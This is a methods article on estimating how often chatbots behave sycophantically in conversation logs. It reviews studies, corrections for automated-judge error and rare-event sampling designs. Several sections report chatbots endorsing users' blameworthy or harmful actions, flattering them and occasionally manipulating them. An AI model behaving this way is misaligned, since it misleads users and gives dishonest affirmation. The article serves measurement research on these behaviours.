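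The later study by Cheng and colleagues, which tested 11 models, uses a narrower measure. It counts only answers that explicitly take a position, and measures how often they endorse what the user did. For the same open-ended questions, the human rate was 39%, and the study reports that the models' rate was "47% higher". This seems to mean 47 percentage points, because the results for individual models are given as differences from the 39% baseline. That would put the models at about 86%, whereas a relative increase of 47% would put them at only 57%. A typical model explicitly took a position in only 885 of its 3,027 answers, so either figure describes less than a third of the replies.

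The models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the posts where the Reddit crowd had blamed the user. The human baseline is 0% because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deception or irresponsibility.

A human baseline depends on who supplies the answers. In the ELEPHANT study, the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, and Cheng and colleagues say these answers probably reflect American norms. Readers may also vote for blunter answers than a friend would give in private. The same people would probably have offered comfort in more than 22% of their answers if they had been talking to a distressed friend. Cheng and colleagues say they do not treat the human answer to an open-ended question as the correct one.

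Chat logs don't include human answers, so researchers would have to recruit people to reply to a sample of the logged messages. Even then, the comparison would show only how much more often chatbots offer validation than people do. If people offer validation in 22% of answers and a chatbot does in 76%, some of the chatbot's validation is presumably normal, but researchers couldn't tell from the baseline which replies are excessive.

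### How far human raters agree

Definitions are more useful if different people apply them in the same way. For ELEPHANT, three annotators each labelled 150 examples per measure, and their agreement was at least 0.63 on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. They had first discussed their disagreements in a pilot round, and all three knew the project, so people working only from the written definitions might agree less.

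Moore and colleagues report a kappa of 0.613 across their 28 codes, with three raters per message. The raters were co-authors who had already revised the codebook over several rounds. All three agreed on 88% of randomly chosen messages, but mostly because the code was clearly absent. In the 25 random cases where a majority thought that a code applied, only 13 verdicts were unanimous. Among messages that the judge had flagged, all three raters agreed on 60%. The raters therefore disagreed most often about possible cases, which are the cases that determine the prevalence.

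Sharma and colleagues had one person label their evaluation set of 50 conversations. Those labels show how well a model's labels match that person's, but not whether a second person would have chosen the same severity levels.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, started from how sycophancy appears to ordinary readers. They drew 30 statements from dictionaries and earlier research, then had 877 people in three studies each read a conversation and rate the chatbot. Statistical analysis of which ratings rose and fell together reduced the list to eight statements in three groups:

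- **Uncritical agreement**, such as supporting the user's viewpoint
- **Obsequiousness**, such as excessive flattery
- **Excitement**, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

In the second and third studies, some chatbots were instructed to flatter and agree with the user, and others to challenge the user. On the five-point scale, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in the second study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the third. So the scale detects deliberate sycophancy well. Real chatbots are likely to fall between these extremes, where they are harder to tell apart.

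The scale's internal consistency was also good (0.86 and 0.83, where 1 is the maximum), meaning that people who rated a chatbot high on one statement tended to do so on the others. This doesn't show that two people would rate the same conversation alike, and each participant rated only one. To estimate prevalence from the scores, researchers would also need to choose a cut-off, and that choice could matter a lot because the challenging chatbots averaged nearly 3.

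Readers who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, although the correlations were modest (0.32 and 0.24). Raters may therefore disagree partly because they value warmth differently. Users may also disagree with raters. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted affirmation, while others found similar language irritating. A definition should therefore specify whether the label reflects what the user wanted or what was good for them.

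### What the transcript leaves out

Labellers can agree about a conversation and all be wrong if they lack the facts. For example, they may not know whether the woman's sister is really punishing her or is in hospital. Under Anthropic's criteria, labellers partly avoid this problem by judging whether Claude was too confident given a one-sided account, which doesn't require knowing the truth. This doesn't work for praise, because labellers have to assess the work to decide whether the praise was proportionate.

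Including roleplay can inflate the counts, but excluding it can miss real cases. A character in a story can call the user a chosen prophet without anyone believing it, so most codebooks exclude fiction. But one participant in the study of delusional spirals began by writing a screenplay and ended up with romantic feelings for the chatbot that played a character in it. There may not be a single message that marks where the fiction stopped. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the judge distinguish roleplay from sincere statements, and they still warn that their tool is imperfect.

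Regret is good evidence that advice went against a user's values. Sharma and colleagues looked for it and found users who had sent messages the chatbot drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who regret following advice may never return to say so, or may do so in a new conversation that researchers can't link to the first. A transcript without regret is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

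Earlier sessions and stored memory can change a chatbot's reply. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students replace their usual chatbot with another for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum, in all of which other users had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

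Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from that history. The table shows the sycophancy rate without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | Rate without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
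| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Extra text alone can also increase sycophancy, which rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers added unrelated, machine-written conversations instead.

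Logs without stored memory, such as WildChat, could therefore understate sycophancy in products that store memory. The results for GPT 5.1 show that this doesn't apply to every model. There is also no standard correction, since the effect ranges from nothing to 45 points.

In these advice tasks, a labeller could still recognise a sycophantic reply without seeing the student's history. They would need that history to recognise what Jain and colleagues call perspective sycophancy, where a chatbot slants its explanations towards a user's opinions. Jain and colleagues had two of the models explain possible government policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views. The match improved, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only where the model had correctly inferred those views from the student's history. A labeller who doesn't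 know the student's politics could mistake such an explanation for an ordinary description of a policy.

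## Correcting for the mistakes of automated judges

Even with a clear definition, a judge will mislabel some conversations. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, about half of its flags will be false and the apparent prevalence will be nearly double the true rate.

The apparent rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

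As the behaviour gets rarer, there are fewer correct flags, but the number of false alarms stays almost constant. The table shows this for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99.

| True rate | Apparent rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 9% | 8.1% | 11% |
| 30% | 24.7% | 3% |

This judge overestimates any rate below about 4.8% and underestimates any rate above it. It also understates improvement. If a company cut the true rate from 1% to 0.3%, a fall of 70%, the apparent rate would fall by only 31%. A relative change such as the 69% fall that OpenAI reported for GPT-5's free users is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues write their judge's prompts to minimize false alarms, provided the judge still catches enough true cases.

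### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which researchers now apply to judges. It comes from solving the equation above for the true rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) from both sides gives:

apparent rate + specificity − 1 = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Dividing by the bracket then gives the correction:

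true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 2% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.8. If its specificity is 0.99, the true rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. If its specificity is 0.98, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 0.97 the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. With a specificity of 0.99, raising the sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the estimate only from 1.4% to 1.1%.

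Researchers have to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a group of conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. In an invented example, a judge labels a million conversations from a log and flags 2.0% of them. People and the judge then both label another 2,000 conversations, drawn at random from the same log.

| | People: sycophantic | People: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
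| Judge flags it | 22 | 20 |
| Judge does not flag it | 6 | 1,952 |

People found 28 cases (1.4%) and the judge flagged 42 (2.1%). The judge flagged 22 of the 28 cases people found, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.79. It correctly left 1,952 of the other 1,972 unflagged, so its estimated specificity is 0.99. The corrected rate for the log is 1.27%.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both error rates as well as in the apparent rate. If V is the variance of each estimate, an approximate formula is:

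variance of the corrected rate ≈ (V(apparent rate) + true rate² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − true rate)² × V(specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

In the example, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.9%. Uncertainty about specificity contributes 83% of the variance, while uncertainty about the apparent rate contributes less than 1%. Treating the two error rates as exact would give an interval from 1.24% to 1.31%, which is far too narrow.

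Human labels on additional clean conversations would therefore improve the estimate, while having the judge label another million conversations would barely help. Dobi and colleagues plan their human checks accordingly. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but they apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between judge and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the example, the false-positive rate is half the measured rate, so the correction would apply.

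The correction removes bias but adds variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, which found that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one. The risk is greatest when Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is small. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. The correction divides by J, so a value near zero magnifies every error in the numerator.

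The correction is most reliable when the label is easy to judge. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a model to find Texas police reports of car crashes involving a pregnant person. Based on a sample that people checked without seeing the model's answers, the model's estimated sensitivity was 0.999 and its specificity 1.000. The model had confirmed 5,333 crashes. Correcting for its errors and for reports that an earlier keyword filter missed gave a final estimate of 5,467, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577. But it is much easier to tell whether a report mentions a pregnancy than whether praise is excessive.

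### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It starts from an identity that holds for any set of conversations, if each label counts as 1 or 0:

average human label = average judge label + average of (human label − judge label)

The judge has labelled the whole log, so researchers know the first average on the right. They don't know the second, but a random calibration set gives an unbiased estimate of it, whatever mistakes the judge makes. In the example, the estimated rate is 2.0% + (1.4% − 2.1%), or 1.3%.

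The gap, meaning the human label minus the judge's label, is +1 for the 6 cases the judge missed, −1 for the 20 false alarms and 0 for the other 1,974 conversations. Its variance is about 26/2,000, or 0.013. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points for the average gap.

That is hardly better than using the 2,000 human labels alone, which give 1.4% with a standard error of 0.26 points. For a rare behaviour, the variance of PPI is roughly proportional to the number of mistakes the judge makes in the calibration set (26 here), while the variance of the human-only estimate is roughly proportional to the number of true cases (28). PPI is therefore more precise only if more than about half of the judge's flags are correct, a condition that many judges of rare behaviours will not meet.

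A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this problem by relying on the judge only as far as its labels are informative:

estimated rate = human rate in the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate in the log − judge's rate in the calibration set)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Researchers choose the λ that minimises the estimate's variance, which is 0.52 in the example. The estimate is then 1.4% + 0.52 × (2.0% − 2.1%), or 1.35%, with a standard error of 0.20 points. Without the judge, that precision would take roughly 3,300 human labels instead of 2,000.

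### Newer estimators and when each does better

An efficient estimator has the smallest possible variance in large samples. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive one that replaces each judge label with the chance that a conversation with that label is a true case. In the example, 52.4% of the flagged calibration conversations were sycophantic (22 of 42), as were 0.3% of the unflagged ones (6 of 1,958). The judge flagged 2.0% of the log, so the estimate is 2.0% × 52.4% + 98.0% × 0.3%, or 1.35% when calculated with unrounded shares.

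This matches the PPI++ estimate, as expected. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, the two methods and maximum likelihood are all equivalent in large samples. Maximum likelihood chooses the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels most probable. They also prove that in large samples, ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The table applies each method to the invented example.

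| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.40% | 0.26 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.27% | 0.31 |
| PPI | 1.30% | 0.25 |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | 1.35% | 0.20 |

The differences were larger in a test on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often visitors preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes for 10% of the comparisons and a judge's verdicts for the rest. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. In some comparisons, the uncorrected judge's intervals never contained the true rate. But preferences between two good models are close to 50%, and the accompanying simulations included no true rate below 10%. The large-sample theory may be unreliable when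 a calibration set contains only five or ten cases.

Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, can use more information than the judge's label. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, train a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other features, which for chat logs could include topic and length. They then give each document a corrected value:

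corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of human labelling

The second term applies only to conversations that people labelled. Suppose the model predicts 0.52 for a conversation that had a 1 in 500 chance of being labelled by a person. If nobody labels it, its value stays at 0.52. If a person labels it sycophantic, its value becomes 0.52 + 500 × (1 − 0.52), or 240.52. That value isn't meaningful for a single conversation, but the average over the log is an unbiased estimate of the rate. To keep the estimate unbiased, researchers never use a conversation's human label to train the model that predicts that label.

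DSL and PPI belong to a family of methods that predict the labels and then correct the predictions. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that these methods need no assumptions about the judge's errors. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), DSL does need every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being labelled by a human. These chances can differ between items, which is useful when cases are rare.

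Egami and colleagues tested DSL on collections of about 500 documents, with 100 human labels per collection. On a misinformation task, the language model's labels were 78% accurate, but the uncorrected rate was off by 9 points and its 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate. DSL removed the bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was only 57% accurate, DSL reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.9. On an emotion task, the typical error was 2.9 points for the uncorrected rates and 3.2 for DSL, but the uncorrected intervals contained the true rate only 67% of the time.

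Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared DSL and PPI directly in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* and found that DSL was more accurate on average across four datasets. But on one of them, DSL did worse than using the expert labels alone, and they could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The comparison covered regression coefficients rather than prevalence, so it is only a rough guide here.

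With few human labels, it can help to accept a little bias in exchange for less variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the calibration set makes plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unrestricted methods. A version that treated conversations separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. But if the range is wrong, more data won't remove the resulting bias. For rare behaviours, a wrong range for the false-positive rate distorts the estimate most.

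| Situation | Method with the best support |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge and a random calibration set from the same log | PPI++ or the efficient estimator |
| Judge that gives graded scores | Efficient estimator with a flexible curve relating scores to human labels |
| Informative extra features, or unequal chances of human labelling | DSL |
| Very few human labels | Restricted maximum likelihood |
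| Only published error rates for the judge | Rogan–Gladen |

### Error rates that change between logs, models and topics

PPI doesn't let an outsider measure a judge's errors on WildChat and use them to correct a rate from another log, because the gap between the human and judge rates depends on how common the behaviour is. In a log with a true rate of 5%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 4.95%, so the gap is almost zero. Adding that gap to an apparent rate of 2.0% from another log would leave it essentially uncorrected.

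The Rogan–Gladen method can use error rates measured on one log to correct the estimate for another, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.99 on WildChat but 0.98 on a company's traffic, perhaps because the company's users have more emotional conversations. If the true rate in that traffic is 1.3%, the judge will flag 3.0%. Correcting with WildChat's error rates gives 2.5%, nearly twice the true rate.

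The same problem arises when researchers compare two chatbots using one calibration set. Fiedler had judges grade the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But the judge Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 versus 0.38 for Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points.

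| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With a shared calibration set, the correction made the error worse and produced a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but passing this check does not guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. A study that compares the sycophancy of two chatbots should therefore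 have human labels for both.

The judge's error rates can also vary between topics within one log. A random calibration set averages over the topics correctly, so the overall corrected rate is still unbiased, but the corrected rates for individual topics may be biased. Suppose the judge flags 10% of relationship conversations. With the overall specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.8, the corrected rate is 11.4%. If the specificity for relationship conversations is actually 0.95, the corrected rate should be 6.7%.

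If a judge's error rate varies by topic, a change in the mix of topics can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of emotional conversations and 0.5% of others. If the emotional share of traffic grows from 10% to 20%, false alarms rise from about 0.75% to 1% of conversations. A calibration set from the earlier period would not show this increase. A calibration set in English also does not measure the judge's errors in Russian, which could matter for WildChat because it has many users in Russia.

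Reweighting a log also changes its mix of topics. If researchers count personal conversations three times in the judge's rate, they have to give them the same extra weight in the calibration set. For the same reason, Dobi and colleagues measure their judge's errors on a random part of each day's sample and apply the same weights. If they checked a convenient set of posts instead, they could get the wrong error rates for the posts that people view most.

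Replacing the judge also changes the error rates. On one Pinterest policy, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 caught was 14 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, while GPT-5.4's was 8 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. Researchers can keep the same human labels when they switch judges, but they have to run the new judge on the labeled conversations.

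### Judges that share the chatbot's tastes

A judge may approve of the kind of flattery the chatbot produces, especially if one company trained both. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) lists self-preference among the biases that earlier studies have measured in judges. A judge with this bias could mistake lavish praise for warmth, which would lower its sensitivity to sycophancy.

If an automated judge underrates sycophancy in chatbots related to it, human labels on a random sample of conversations from the chatbot being evaluated correct for this on average. Without human labels, or with labels only from another chatbot's conversations, the bias could make related chatbots look less sycophantic than their competitors.

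But a judge doesn't always favour models from the same company, so we can't infer the direction of its bias from who made it. Fiedler also used Gemma 4 31B as a judge, and it underrated Gemma 3 in biology. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 11.5 points, a gap similar to the one from Mistral Large's verdicts.

Using several judges helps if their mistakes differ. On the same Pinterest policy, a majority vote of three models gave fewer false alarms than a single reviewer and caught more violations than two of the three models did alone. But a vote can't remove a mistake that all three models make. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence that models make similar judgements. It compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers and found that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time,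 compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Agreement among three AI judges that a reply isn't sycophantic is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

### Disputed human labels

All of these corrections move the judge's rate towards the rate that people would have reported, but people also make mistakes, and even a few false positives can substantially inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour. If people catch every case of sycophancy but wrongly label 0.5% of clean conversations as sycophantic, they will report a rate of about 1.4% when the true rate is 0.9%, and PPI will correct the judge's rate towards 1.4%.

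Having several people label each conversation reduces random mistakes. On the first Pinterest policy, a majority vote of three reviewers caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did and gave 1.9 points fewer false alarms. For sycophancy, though, many disagreements will be about what counts as sycophancy. In the study of delusional spirals by Moore and colleagues, when a majority judged that a code applied, the vote was unanimous only about half the time. If the same were true of the 28 cases in the invented example, the human rate would be 1.4% by majority and 0.7% by unanimous vote. No statistical correction can decide between those definitions, so it would be best to report both figures.

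If researchers have a procedure for settling disputes, they needn't apply it to every conversation. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the DSL correction twice. Ordinary coders label a random sample of the log, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the automated judge's labels. When the coders' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error in their tests by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

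The expert can review disputed conversations more often, but also has to review some that the coders agreed on. Otherwise the method can't detect mistakes that both coders made. The method estimates the rate the expert would have found by reviewing everything, which may still differ from the true rate if the expert has an unusual idea of flattery.

### A judge that caught about one problem in five

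A judge that misses most cases is harder to correct than one that raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues studied an automated assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations, the assistant replied, and a judge scored the results. In one batch, people who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems, such as the assistant losing track of what was in the cart. The automated quality check had caught two of them (22%). A running estimate over several batches put the share caught at about 18%.

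The figure of one in five is very uncertain because it is based on only nine problems, and its 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. It is also a share of recurring problems rather than of bad conversations, so it isn't the sensitivity needed for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The check might catch a larger share of problems in ordinary traffic, since the program generated many difficult orders.

Most of the misses came from how the company used the judge. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check passed all 220. The check failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the judge's scores. The judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and carts under brand voice. A sycophancy judge could fail the same way if its instructions covered excessive praise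 but had no category for giving in when a user objects.

In another batch, of 100 conversations, the automated check found no failures, but people found 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate here, because when the apparent rate is zero, its numerator is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative. The estimate therefore can't be above zero for any judge that does better than chance.

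A flag rate of zero doesn't by itself put a limit on the true rate either. With no flags in 100 conversations, the check's flag rate is probably below 3.7%. To get a limit on the rate of problems, researchers would have to divide that by the check's sensitivity, which could have been zero. But if they knew that a judge had a sensitivity of 0.8, no flags in 100,000 conversations would put the true rate below about 0.004%.

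The human count in that batch was probably too low as well. When two annotators separately labelled 80 of the test conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

A random calibration set can still be used to estimate the rate when the judge flags nothing. If people find 28 cases among 2,000 conversations and the judge flags none there or in the rest of the log, PPI gives 0% + (1.4% − 0%) = 1.4%, which is the human rate. If people find none either, the true rate is probably below about 0.15%, assuming they would have recognised a case. The judge's million labels don't lower that limit, because it depends only on the 2,000 human labels.

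## Choosing conversations for human labelling when the behaviour is rare

A random sample contains few cases of a rare behaviour. If a chatbot manipulates its user in one conversation in a thousand, people who label 2,000 random conversations will find two cases on average, and about one time in seven they will find none. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, would take about 96,000 labels, nearly all of them on conversations without manipulation.

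Labellers can find more cases for the same effort if they read a larger share of the conversations that a judge scores highly. The resulting sample overrepresents the behaviour, as a log of volunteers' conversations may. But here the researchers set each conversation's chance of selection, so they can correct the overrepresentation exactly.

### Stratified and importance sampling

In stratified sampling, researchers divide the log into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each at a different rate. They then weight each label by one over its conversation's chance of selection, π:

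estimated rate = (sum of y/π over the labelled conversations) / N

y is 1 if a conversation shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of conversations in the log. In a hypothetical example, a judge flags 20,000 of a million conversations, and people label 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 20,000 | 980,000 |
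| Conversations people label | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 | 1 in 980 |
| Cases people find | 300 | 1 |
| Estimated cases in the log | 6,000 | 980 |

The weighted estimate is 6,980 cases, or 0.70% of conversations. Without the weights, the rate would be 301 in 2,000, or 15%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,000 conversations would have a standard error of 0.19 points, and would need about 6,600 conversations to bring it down to 0.10.

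The one unflagged case accounts for 92% of the remaining variance. It adds 980 conversations to the estimate, as much as 49 flagged cases. The estimate would be 0.60% if people had found no unflagged cases and 0.80% if they had found two. Any of these results could easily occur by chance. If the true rate among unflagged conversations is one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 has no cases 37% of the time, one case 37% of the time, and more than one 26% of the time.

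The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.50% to 0.90%. Its lower end is below the 0.60% that the flagged cases alone contribute. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found this kind of interval among the least accurate in simulations with small samples and extreme proportions. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, did better. For one case in 1,000, it runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, or about 25 to 5,450 unflagged cases in the log. The overall rate could therefore be from 0.6% to 1.1%, even before allowing for chance among the flagged conversations.

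More labels should therefore go to the unflagged group. The best split, known as Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample size proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Here that means labelling about 460 flagged and 1,540 unflagged conversations, which reduces the standard error to 0.09 points. A flagged conversation would still be about 15 times as likely to get a label as an unflagged one.

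Oversampling helps much less if the judge misses many cases. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, calculate the gain for a trait that 5% of people have. If half the people in the high-risk group have the trait and that group contains every case, the best allocation cuts the variance by 90% compared with sampling everyone at the same rate. If half the group still has the trait but the group contains only half of all cases, the variance falls by 15%.

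Importance sampling gives each conversation its own chance of being selected, which rises gradually with its score, instead of sorting conversations into groups. (The term also covers a different technique in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which samples a model's possible replies to a single prompt.) The score can be a judge's estimate of how sycophantic a conversation is, but it can also measure something else. If researchers plan to combine human labels with a judge's, *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) recommends oversampling the conversations the judge is most likely to get wrong, such as those on which several models disagree.

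The judge's error rates need the same weights. In the example, the judge flagged 300 of the 301 cases people found, an apparent sensitivity of 99.7%. Weighting changes those counts to 6,000 of 6,980, a sensitivity of 86%. Specificity is 59% without weights and 98.6% with them. Using the unweighted rates in a correction formula would give a meaningless estimate of prevalence.

Real validation sets show the same distortion. Moore and colleagues checked their judge against 280 labels for messages it had flagged and 280 for random messages. Over the whole set, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the non-cases and caught 96% of the cases. On the random half alone, it wrongly flagged 12% and caught 76%, though the second figure is based on only 25 cases. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) also chose responses for human labelling so as to include enough rare ones. It reports 92.4% agreement between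 model and human labels and warns that this figure does not describe accuracy in the population.

Some researchers search for extra cases but leave them out of the rate. *RealCompanion* (2026) studied chat messages that can't be answered without remembering earlier ones. A proportional sample of 1,169 usable messages contained only 40 of these, so the researchers searched the rest of the log and added 364 more. They calculated rates only from the proportional sample, where the share was about 3%. Pooling the two sets without weights would have raised it to 26%.

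### Cases that a first filter discards

Having people read only the conversations the judge flags would save money, but the unflagged ones would have no chance of selection, so no weighting could make up for their absence. In the example, this would give a rate of 0.60%, with a narrow interval that doesn't reflect the missing cases. *The Measurement Revolution?* makes the same objection to a common practice in social science, where researchers label only texts containing certain keywords and then apply the results to all texts.

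A filter can miss a large share of the cases even if it is wrong about very few of the conversations it discards. In the example, one in a thousand discarded conversations is a case, but these make up 14% of all cases. At the upper end of the exact interval, they would make up nearly half. The missed cases are also likely to be the subtle ones, such as manipulation without obvious threats or guilt trips.

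Kalton and Anderson cite two rules of thumb from the statistician W. Edwards Deming for when a cheap first screen is worthwhile. The expensive check should cost at least six times as much as the screen, preferably 40 times or more. The rate of cases among people the screen rejects should be less than a quarter of the overall rate. Chat logs easily meet the first condition. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) had a language model label chatbot replies for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. A person paid $15 an hour who reads one conversation a minute costs about 800 times as much. The second condition is harder to confirm. One case in 1,000 unflagged conversations is within the limit, but the exact confidence interval extends well beyond it.

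Checking a random sample of what a filter discards gives an estimate of how many cases it missed. In their study of pregnancy in police crash reports, Rafe and Das used a keyword filter that picked out 6,840 of 5,018,079 reports. They then ran their model on a random sample of 499,306 of the others, about a tenth. Their final estimate was only 2.5% above the number of crashes they had confirmed with the model among the flagged reports. A keyword filter for sycophancy would probably miss far more, because a chatbot can flatter someone without using any particular word.

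Medical researchers who don't check people who screened negative have to assume how many cases the screening missed or report only a lower bound. *A prevalence study of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Russia* could not arrange its planned examination of some children who screened negative, so its estimate depends on an assumed sensitivity. *Newborn Screening Protocols and Positive Predictive Value for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia Vary* did not follow up babies who screened negative for that hormone disorder, and presents its prevalence as a lower bound. Someone who labels only flagged conversations could also report a lower bound, provided the human labels are right.

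### Pinterest's daily system

Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for more than a year to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

An item's chance in each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The risk scores come from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, but the scores affect only which items enter the sample. A language model then labels those items, and the calculation divides each label by the item's chance of selection. The small constant gives even an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. New items without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median.

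Dobi and colleagues tested the design on 300,000 invented items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 items each. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone.

Relying more heavily on the score improved the estimate only up to a point. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though violations then made up a fifth of the sample. The fourth power makes an item scoring 0.8 16 times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular one scoring 0.4. Low-scoring violations therefore seldom appear in the sample, and each one that does has a very large weight, like the single unflagged case in the earlier example.

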